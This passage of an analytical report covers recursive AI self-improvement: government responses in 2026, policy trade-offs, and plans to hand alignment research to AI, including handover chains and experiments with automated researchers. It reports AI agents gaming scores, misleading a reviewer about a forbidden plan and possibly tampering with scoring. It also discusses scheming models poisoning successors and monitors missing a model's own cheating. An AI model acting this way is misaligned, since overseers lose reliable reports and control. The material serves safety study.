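People may also lose control without any clear change from weak to strong recursion. Conitzer describes researchers who still approve every step, but who no longer understand the proposals and accept them because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares them to a judge deciding bail after an opaque computer program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers may find it much harder to overrule a system that knows more than they do. To enforce Ball's own standard,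 a regulator would have to test whether the people in charge could recognise a bad proposal and stop it.

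## How governments have planned for self-improving AI

In an essay on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei went further than most governments had by calling for a legal speed limit on AI development. President Trump had refused to slow AI development, and more than 20 other leaders had asked for common safety standards without mentioning recursive self-improvement (RSI). But on the day of Amodei's essay, Britain's prime minister warned that RSI was bringing the world close to "a dangerous tipping point".

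### The White House Accord and the refusal to slow down

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again, and an independent board committee will oversee the results.

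These commitments mention cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that break into technical systems, but not RSI or automated AI research. The companies promised to monitor models during training as well as after release, so an auditor might look at a model that does research inside the company. However, nobody has to measure how much that model speeds up the research.

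*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that as AI develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

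An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and called for a federal definition within 60 days. The new name covers all of today's AI, though it suggests a government preparing for the result of an intelligence explosion. A definition as broad as the name's current use could not serve as a capability threshold.

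Trump had already rejected stricter rules, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to the Slovak outlet Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI*. The Associated Press reported that on the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His argument resembles Aschenbrenner's case for racing but doesn't depend on it. Given ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead, his argument is also weaker against a short delay than a long one.

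The United States has been more willing to talk to China about AI than to slow its own development. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But accident reports wouldn't show how fast each country's research was moving, which both governments would need to know to agree on a joint slowdown.

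### The heads of state's call

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. The 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. They cited warnings that the pace of development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". This is the usual worry about recursive self-improvement, but the signatories did not say what might cause such a pace.

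They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

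The first request leaves a gap for RSI. A developer can use a model for AI research months before selling it, so if "deployment" means public release, evaluators would examine the model only after it had helped to build its successor. The third request comes closer to a plan for RSI, because it would give governments an agreed moment to meet. But the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Brakel's demand that companies immediately limit their use of RSI was a reply to this statement, which included no such restriction.

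### Britain's warning

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, mentioned RSI to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and described its full form. He said that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, at which point AI could improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

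Burnham relied on a letter dated the previous day from the directors of the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced models (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The directors wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

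The fullest press account of the letter, by Inc. Russia (2026), explains what worried the institute. Each OpenAI researcher now manages AI agents that do, on average, nearly six eight-hour workdays of work a day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This could happen long before full RSI. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some, so officials could learn about a dangerous ability late.

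The directors thought automated research could speed up progress considerably in 2027, but said they did not know when or by how much. A shortage of computing power or training data could hold it back, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of their figures came from the developers' own estimates. Burnham's phrase "tipping point" suggests more certainty than the directors expressed in the letter it was based on.

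By the tests for influence, this is the best example of a government acting on the scenario. The letter came before the announcement, and Burnham gave RSI itself as his reason. He also changed course by setting up a cabinet committee on AI that he chairs and promising to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He aims to agree a "Manchester Compact" there, which would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

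The same announcement listed a cybersecurity bill and £500 million from the Budget for testing models, cyber defence and protecting public services. Both are justified even without RSI, since a cyberattack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham thought AI had assisted it. None of the measures limits how a developer may use AI in research. The institute's planned standards on monitoring models, risk management and transparency about automated research come closest, but they would be voluntary.

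Timing is the plan's biggest weakness. Britain is due to host the G20 leaders in November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world had to move faster than that. If Anthropic continued to progress at the rate in METR's central estimate, then before the leaders met it would make as much progress as would have taken nearly two years at its earlier pace. Governments would still have to turn any agreement into law after the meeting.

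### Laws that reach inside companies

Some existing rules apply before a model's release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send summaries of those assessments to the state. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code lists self-improvement as a possible source of a loss of human control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets safety duties for large developers.

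Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these measures are inadequate. They say the reporting rules either don't properly cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify what the company must measure. A developer could therefore file a careful assessment of the chance that its model escapes, but leave out whether the model had doubled the speed of research. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress is more specific than the law, but Anthropic can change it.

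### Advice for governments that cannot wait for proof

Twenty-two people wrote that paper, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They think an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible, and they identify specific unknowns.

The main estimate is of *r*, the returns to research effort. In the growth model, *r* is λ divided by β, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

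The need for computing power to run experiments might well be another obstacle to a software explosion. Based on the limited data available, an explosion cannot happen if experiments need computing power in proportion to the size of training runs, but it can if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Chan and colleagues report evidence on both sides and say that only more data can settle the question. AI companies hold much of that data, so a regulator could learn a lot from reports on how a developer divides its research budget among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research.

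They recommend that governments prepare in three ways. The first is to find out what companies are doing, through standard reports and perhaps through inspectors who work inside the company, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations. The second is to prepare ways to slow automated research, such as limits on how much capability can rise in a given period, or procedures for pausing particular work at a data centre. The third is to write emergency plans and build defences that take years to put in place. Governments would prepare early but activate the stronger measures only when evidence arrives, because an intelligence explosion would be over before a legislature starting from nothing could respond.

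Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depicts an extreme version of this. The paper's weakness is that it presents nearly every measure as something policymakers "should consider". It sets no thresholds and gives little help to a government that has the time or political support for only one new law. Its authors come from rival companies, universities and think tanks, and may not have been able to agree on more.

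In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) introduce a taxonomy of activities relevant to RSI. They then look for policies that perform well across a range of plausible trajectories, so that a government need not bet on one. It matters especially for their assessment that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no system a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson similarly asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

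Sarma and colleagues also point to a danger that exists at today's pace of progress. AI systems that do research inside a company have access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Somebody who compromised one of these systems could subtly influence the models it helps to build. Protecting them is a good example of a policy that would be worthwhile whether progress slows down or explodes.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives European policymakers five scenarios, each with two endings. They vary in whether automated research makes AI rapidly more capable or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. The centre chose them partly to provoke thought and suggests using them to test whether a policy would work in different futures.

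In its slowest scenario, *Plateau*, progress has levelled off by late 2026 because developers have run out of good data and investors. METR found roughly the opposite at Anthropic, but the scenario is still useful. In one ending, a group strips the safeguards from a freely available model in December 2027, and criminals use it to attack shops, logistics networks and town governments. This could happen without any AI improving itself. A ministry that had prepared only for an intelligence explosion would have concentrated on a few leading companies and missed this threat. Better cyber defences would help whether progress levels off or accelerates.

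Governments can also rehearse for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest war games that simulate one, and mention Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players run companies and countries in an AI race. Its facilitators reported in 2024, after 43 games, that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and that cybersecurity was critical. These results describe how people behave under the game's rules. The designers decide how quickly AI improves, so a game cannot show whether an explosion is likely. But by playing, officials can discover in advance that they don't know who has the authority to order a pause.

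### Choosing a policy under three speeds of progress

Suppose a government can adopt one of three policies. It can require developers to report on automated research, make them wait before using each new model to build the next, or start a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, like the Manhattan Project for AGI that an American commission recommended in 2024. The illustrative scores below compare the outcome of each policy with that of doing nothing. The expected value assumes a 60 per cent chance of slow progress, 30 per cent of moderate progress and 10 per cent of an intelligence explosion.

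| Policy | Slow | Moderate | Explosive | Expected value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | −1 | 10 | 20 | 4.4 | 40 |
| Waiting period | −10 | 5 | 60 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Crash programme | −30 | 15 | 30 | −10.5 | 30 |

Reporting costs little and gives some warning. Waiting delays useful products if progress is slow but gains time if there is an intelligence explosion. The crash programme wastes a lot of money if progress is slow. In an explosion, it might win a valuable lead or end in disaster, and the figure of 30 is a compromise between those two outcomes.

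Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same scenario. Waiting scores 9 points less than reporting if progress is slow, and 10 points less than the crash programme if progress is moderate. No policy scores better than waiting in an intelligence explosion, so the largest regret from waiting is 10. Reporting has a regret of 40 in an explosion.

Reporting has the highest expected value, so a government that trusts its probabilities should choose it. A government that wants to avoid the largest mistake should choose waiting, which has the smallest worst-case regret. Waiting also has the higher expected value if the chance of an explosion exceeds about 16 per cent and slow progress remains twice as likely as moderate progress.

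The choice depends as much on the scores as on the rule, however. Lifland estimated that Amodei's legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. If that reduced the benefit of waiting in an explosion from 60 to 25, an explosion would have to be about 61 per cent likely before waiting had the higher expected value. Alternatively, somebody who shares Aschenbrenner's view might give the crash programme 100 in an explosion. Its worst regret would then be 29, compared with 40 for waiting and 80 for reporting, so minimising regret would favour the crash programme, even though the rule sounds cautious. A government using this rule doesn't have to agree on how likely an explosion is, but its decision depends more on what it thinks would happen in one.

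The government could also combine the first two policies by requiring reports now and imposing a wait if they show acceleration. If the wait came late and so was worth only 45 in an explosion, the combination would have an expected value of 6.9 and a worst regret of 15. That expected value is higher than any of the three policies achieves alone, and the worst regret is close to the lowest among them. Chan and colleagues propose essentially this combination. However, the growth model's two worlds are hard to tell apart at first, and if the reports didn't reveal an explosion early enough, the government would be left with reporting alone.

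### The case against planning around an explosion

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that plans of this kind focus on the wrong thing, because an AI would have to test its ideas for a new weapon in the physical world, and intelligence doesn't make cells divide or materials corrode any faster.

In his model, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but every test takes the same time. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is right and a test takes a week. An ordinary researcher deliberately picks a right one 10 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, so 19 per cent of the tests succeed. A superintelligent researcher deliberately picks a right one 90 per cent of the time, so 91 per cent succeed. The ordinary researcher averages a little over five weeks per success and the superintelligent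 one 1.1 weeks, which is almost five times as fast. Even a perfect researcher would still need a week per success.

Luuk simulated agents working through chains of discoveries, assuming that physical experiments take 100 times as long as digital tests. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish with physical experiments, compared with 9.4 with digital tests. He concludes that governments should worry less about how intelligent AI becomes and more about what it has permission to do and which secrets it can read.

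Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. An intelligent researcher might also design a quicker test, run fifty tests at once or learn more from a failure, but Luuk's agents can't do any of these. Davidson made this point about AI research in his talk at Anthropic. More importantly, the loop in an intelligence explosion runs mostly on computers, and Luuk accepts that his bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work. The physical world could therefore delay the new weapons and medicines that follow an explosion without delaying the explosion itself much.

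Chan and colleagues partly agree with him. They think even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation remain slow. But slow physical work doesn't always make people safer. AI could help to design both a virus and a vaccine, and the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. A government relying on slow physical work for protection would need to build its factories and stockpiles in advance.

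Another objection is that officials are basing their plans on evidence from companies that profit from excitement about AI. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that it depends on developers' figures, and RAND found no systematic reporting that could replace them. This is a good reason to doubt any particular predicted date. Governments still have reason to act, because if they required reports, they could check the companies' claims, including the exaggerated ones.

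One of Luuk's results even supports Amodei's waiting period, a measure designed for an intelligence explosion. When Luuk made agents obtain authorisation for ten key steps in the digital setting, the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8. The delay slowed the faster agent more because it had been wasting so little time. Amodei's waiting period works in the same way, so an official who doubts that intelligence alone can transform the world in a few months could still support it.

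## Plans that count on AI to solve alignment

Anthropic's 14-day wait still lets its researchers use new models for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A more ambitious plan is to have AI do most of this research, so that each generation of models helps make the next one safe as well as more capable. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this plan in July 2023.

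### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and had no way to control it. Its existing methods relied on people judging a model's answers, and people could not reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step.

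Aiming for a human-level automated researcher made the problem look manageable, because people can check the work of a colleague about as able as they are, and a company can run many copies of a program. But people would have to align the first automated researcher themselves. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP interview about the plan, describes the goal as a researcher that is trustworthy as well as capable.

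OpenAI planned to use AI to help people judge difficult work, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them. This test is valuable because failing it would clearly show that the methods didn't work. Passing would be weaker evidence that they did, because a model that becomes misaligned by accident may look different from one trained to be misaligned.

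The team had four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical challenges. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI added in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety community that it had been solved.

The team lasted less than eleven months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. OpenAI said that it had begun integrating the work more deeply with its other research weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Critics of such reorganisations argued that a separate team can better defend its budget.

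Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share of computing power and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. His half-dozen sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but five of the sources supported what Leike had said publicly.

One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each year, or very little until the last year. The promise also referred only to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company's total doubled every year, the promised share would be only 1.25 per cent of the total four years later.

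Altman and Brockman replied to Leike by promising rigorous testing and close feedback. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing models under development and do less theoretical work on future ones. Testing present models is worthwhile, but OpenAI created the Superalignment team because it thought methods that worked on those models would fail on superintelligence.

Superalignment partly meets the tests for influence. OpenAI stated its reasons in advance and hired people for work it might not otherwise have done. The team also published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised, which would have been the most expensive part of the commitment.

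### From intern to researcher

OpenAI still wants to build an automated researcher, but no longer one specifically for alignment. By OpenAI's own measurements, the AI research intern it announced in September 2026 can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI's target date for a full automated researcher is March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving alignment with the help of such a system.

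The target has some support. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. But they also report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. To move from projects lasting days to projects lasting months, a system has to work for longer and also decide which results matter and when to abandon an idea. OpenAI's staff still make those decisions for the intern.

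A general-purpose automated researcher could still help with alignment, because alignment and capabilities research both largely involve training models, running experiments and interpreting the results. For the same reason, OpenAI could just as easily assign it to making models more capable. Whether it makes AI safer depends largely on how OpenAI divides the researcher's time between the two, and the Superalignment team lost out to capabilities work when it competed for chips.

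### Google DeepMind's planning assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AI from causing severe harm. It lists the plan's assumptions about the future and what each one implies for the work, so a reader can see how the recursive self-improvement scenario changed the plan.

One of Shah and colleagues' assumptions is that automated research could plausibly start a runaway feedback loop, though they don't claim that it will. They cite economists who put explosive growth a century or more away and others who think it plausible much sooner, and they find mixed evidence on whether software research yields enough improvement to sustain the loop. But they take the possibility seriously enough to plan for it. If progress accelerated that much, people would have very little time to notice and fix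 new problems, so AI would have to speed up the safety work too.

They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort should produce gradual increases in ability, without a sudden leap from today's chatbots to something that makes all human work obsolete. Developers could then test their methods on each system before building a slightly stronger one, whereas MIRI expects them to get only a single attempt. The assumption limits the size of each step but not how quickly the steps follow one another. During an intelligence explosion, the steps might be small but only days apart, leaving people too little time to do the tests in between.

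The scenario has a modest effect on Google DeepMind's plans. Shah and colleagues write that their approach "may involve AI taking on more tasks" in safety, and that it is not mainly aimed at building an AI that does safety research, though they could adapt it for that. Their preference for methods that fit into current training comes instead from the assumption that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030.

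They also postpone the problem of goal drift, in which a system's goals change over time. This may be a reasonable way to limit the work for a single model, but it leaves a serious gap in any plan that passes responsibility through a long series of models, where small changes could accumulate.

### How the handover works

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute set out the following, more precise version of the plan in order to criticise it.

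1. Researchers build a first system, Agent 0, and confirm that it is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with people on methods for aligning a somewhat more capable Agent 1, and collect evidence about whether the methods have succeeded.
3. The evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
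4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2.

The plan is attractive because nobody has to examine a superintelligence directly. People check the first system, Agent 1, and each system then checks a successor only slightly more capable than itself, so people do less of the work each time and trust in each system depends on the earlier checks. But besides checking whether Agent 1 is honest, people must estimate whether anyone will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent 2. If nobody can evaluate that research, the plan would fail even if Agent 1 were honest.

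Even very reliable handovers become risky when repeated. If each of ten handovers has an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that all ten succeed, each handover would have to be about 99.9 per cent reliable. A developer that built a new generation every 60 days would go through ten handovers in about 20 months.

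Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Assumption about the ten handovers | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent, each 95% reliable | 60% |
| Independent, each 99% reliable | 90% |
| Each 95% reliable, but all succeed or fail together | 95% |
| Risk starts at 5% and halves with each success | 90% |
| Risk starts at 5% and rises one point each time | 37% |

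The chain is safer than the simple calculation implies if the same factor determines whether each handover succeeds. For example, one alignment method might work at every level of ability or at none. In that case, if the first handover succeeded, the other nine would add no risk. One success might also make the next more likely, since a well-aligned AI researcher could find better methods for aligning its successor than people found for aligning it.

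The risk could instead rise as the systems become harder to understand. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. People who no longer do the research may also lose the skill to notice that something is wrong. The later handovers, which involve the most dangerous systems, would then be the least reliable.

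A different kind of dependence, between pieces of evidence, affects the 95 per cent itself. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent writing ten research papers, each providing some evidence that its successor is not scheming. As an illustration, suppose people initially put the chance of scheming at 50 per cent, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten rely on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, the chance falls only to 33 per cent. A safety assessment that wrongly treated the papers as independent could therefore understate the chance of scheming by a factor of hundreds, even if every paper were correct.

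Copies of one model are especially likely to produce evidence of this kind because they share the same training and the same blind spots. Human researchers also share assumptions, and whole fields have been wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who believed that light travelled through an "aether" until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm even though it lasted for decades, but a developer that overrates the safety of Agent 1 may discover its mistake only after deploying the system.

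Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Developers train AI partly on people's approval, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people don't notice. AI researchers may also make errors no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. An agent doesn't have to be hostile to make these mistakes, so checking that Agent 0 isn't scheming would not remove the problem.

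Their argument shows that a false assessment is possible, but not how often one would occur. The best evidence on frequency comes from experiments with AI systems that already do some research.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most encouraging experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study carried out largely at Anthropic. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattering a user's false beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

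For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to behave better. Each agent read the existing research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a description of it before seeing any score. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on several tests and disqualified it if it had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

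They never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one test for each failure entirely secret from them. On all ten secret tests, the highest-scoring method improved on the original model. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety for ideas on the same problems. Each had up to eight hours. They came up with 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

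This comparison heavily favours the agents. The people never learned how their ideas scored, while the agents could see each score and try again. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, compared with about four human ideas. If the scores differed only by luck, an agent would still get the highest score about 97 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. The secret tests make it unlikely that the agents' methods were merely lucky, so the study shows that the agents found useful methods, but not that they are better alignment researchers than people.

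Agents also cost much less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers. For problems that can be scored reliably, it therefore makes sense for people to design the tests and for agents to search for methods that pass them.

The agents also may not need much human direction on such problems, since thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own. But all the agents had read the published research first, and they relied on it. On the flattery problem, 98 per cent of their methods had the model learn from its own unflattering answers, which builds on an earlier method designed by humans.

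Chen and colleagues came closest to a real handover when they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

The result is striking for so little data, but the early version had already received some training related to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most importantly, Sonnet 5 did only half of what the handover plan requires. It helped to align another model but did not have to assess whether that model could safely be trusted with the next one.

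Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent) and excluded those attempts. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating.

The figure is reassuring, but only about the cheating that the monitoring caught. Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases, which came from copies of itself, so the count would miss any cheating that the model tends to overlook. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

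### Two research questions without a score

Much of alignment research has no score to improve. A researcher has to decide what to measure, whether the measurement means anything, and when an idea has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same Opus 4.8 model on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version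 as a conference reviewer would.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. This surprised the research team's collaborators, nearly all of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed at judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' own, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the research. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for using the model.

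One of these mistakes is especially worrying for the handover plan. An agent tested a few possible warning signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". An agent assessing a model's safety would make the same mistake if it looked for a few signs of scheming, found none and declared the model safe. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, so an honest agent can evidently make this kind of mistake.

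Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem probably isn't limited to one model. Newer models may already do better. Still, the results fit well with those of Chen and colleagues. The same model could search productively when somebody else had defined success, but did badly when it had to recognise success for itself.

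### Whether the plan postpones the hard part

Critics of the handover plan can object that it leaves the central difficulty unsolved. To trust an automated alignment researcher, people must already know how to tell whether an AI is trustworthy and whether its arguments about alignment are sound. If they can do that for very capable systems, they have solved much of the problem. Otherwise, they will have no way to judge the solutions the automated researcher gives them.

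Defenders can answer that checking is often easier than inventing, as when a mathematician follows a proof she could never have found. The work of Kirgis and colleagues offers some support, because the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the human experts later criticised. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one. The reviewers also listed the fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

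The stronger reply is that alignment research would fall behind if only humans did it. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster while alignment research continues at human speed. Alignment researchers would then have about five weeks to handle the new problems that arise in a year at today's pace. Methods with firmer theoretical guarantees might be better, but Shah and colleagues doubt that these methods will be ready in time. On this view, a developer that refuses to automate alignment research ends up with capable systems that it understands even less.

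This is a good reason to automate as much alignment research as possible, but it doesn't solve the problem of unreliable assessment. Automation may also leave alignment research further behind capability research, even if it speeds up both. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures might appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow, while capability research continues to get quick and clear results.

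Developers who give this reply also treat the speed of capability research as fixed, although they help set it. A company that says it has no time for a slower method could gain some by slowing its capability research, at least if its rivals did the same. MIRI would accept this conclusion and stop the research altogether. Someone who thinks a halt is impossible, or that rivals would use the time to pull ahead, has more reason to accept a risky handover, but should admit that competition is part of the justification.

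### What would make the plan checkable

Researchers can test the judgement that a handover requires on questions whose answers they already know, even though they can't run repeated handovers to see how often they end in disaster. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and checking whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They would also test whether agents can accurately predict events that depend on one another, since a safety assessment has to combine pieces of evidence that are also interdependent.

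They also propose measuring how often reviewers miss errors. One team would use an agent to hide errors in a body of alignment research, and another team, with its own AI assistance, would try to find them. If the second team caught all of 300 hidden errors, outsiders could be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about one in a hundred such errors. It might miss more of the errors an agent makes naturally, because those may be harder to find than planted ones.

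Before the results arrive, a developer could also publish what evidence it will require to let Agent 1 take over any research, and which result would make it refuse. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study similarly had to describe each method before learning its score, so they couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. The developer's rule would work like a capability threshold in a safety framework, and would be just as easy to abandon under pressure unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

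Outsiders would need regular information to do so. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research, which important decisions those systems influence, who oversees them, and what has gone wrong. An auditor with these reports could notice if a company had not finished assessing Agent 1 before letting it start work on Agent 2.

The promise of computing power should be the easiest part to check. A developer could state how many hours of chip time it will give to alignment research each quarter and let an auditor compare the figure with its records. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent had no agreed method of calculation, and the public learned that the alignment team had been short of computing power only after the team's leaders resigned.

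## Using future AI to put off or dismiss present problems

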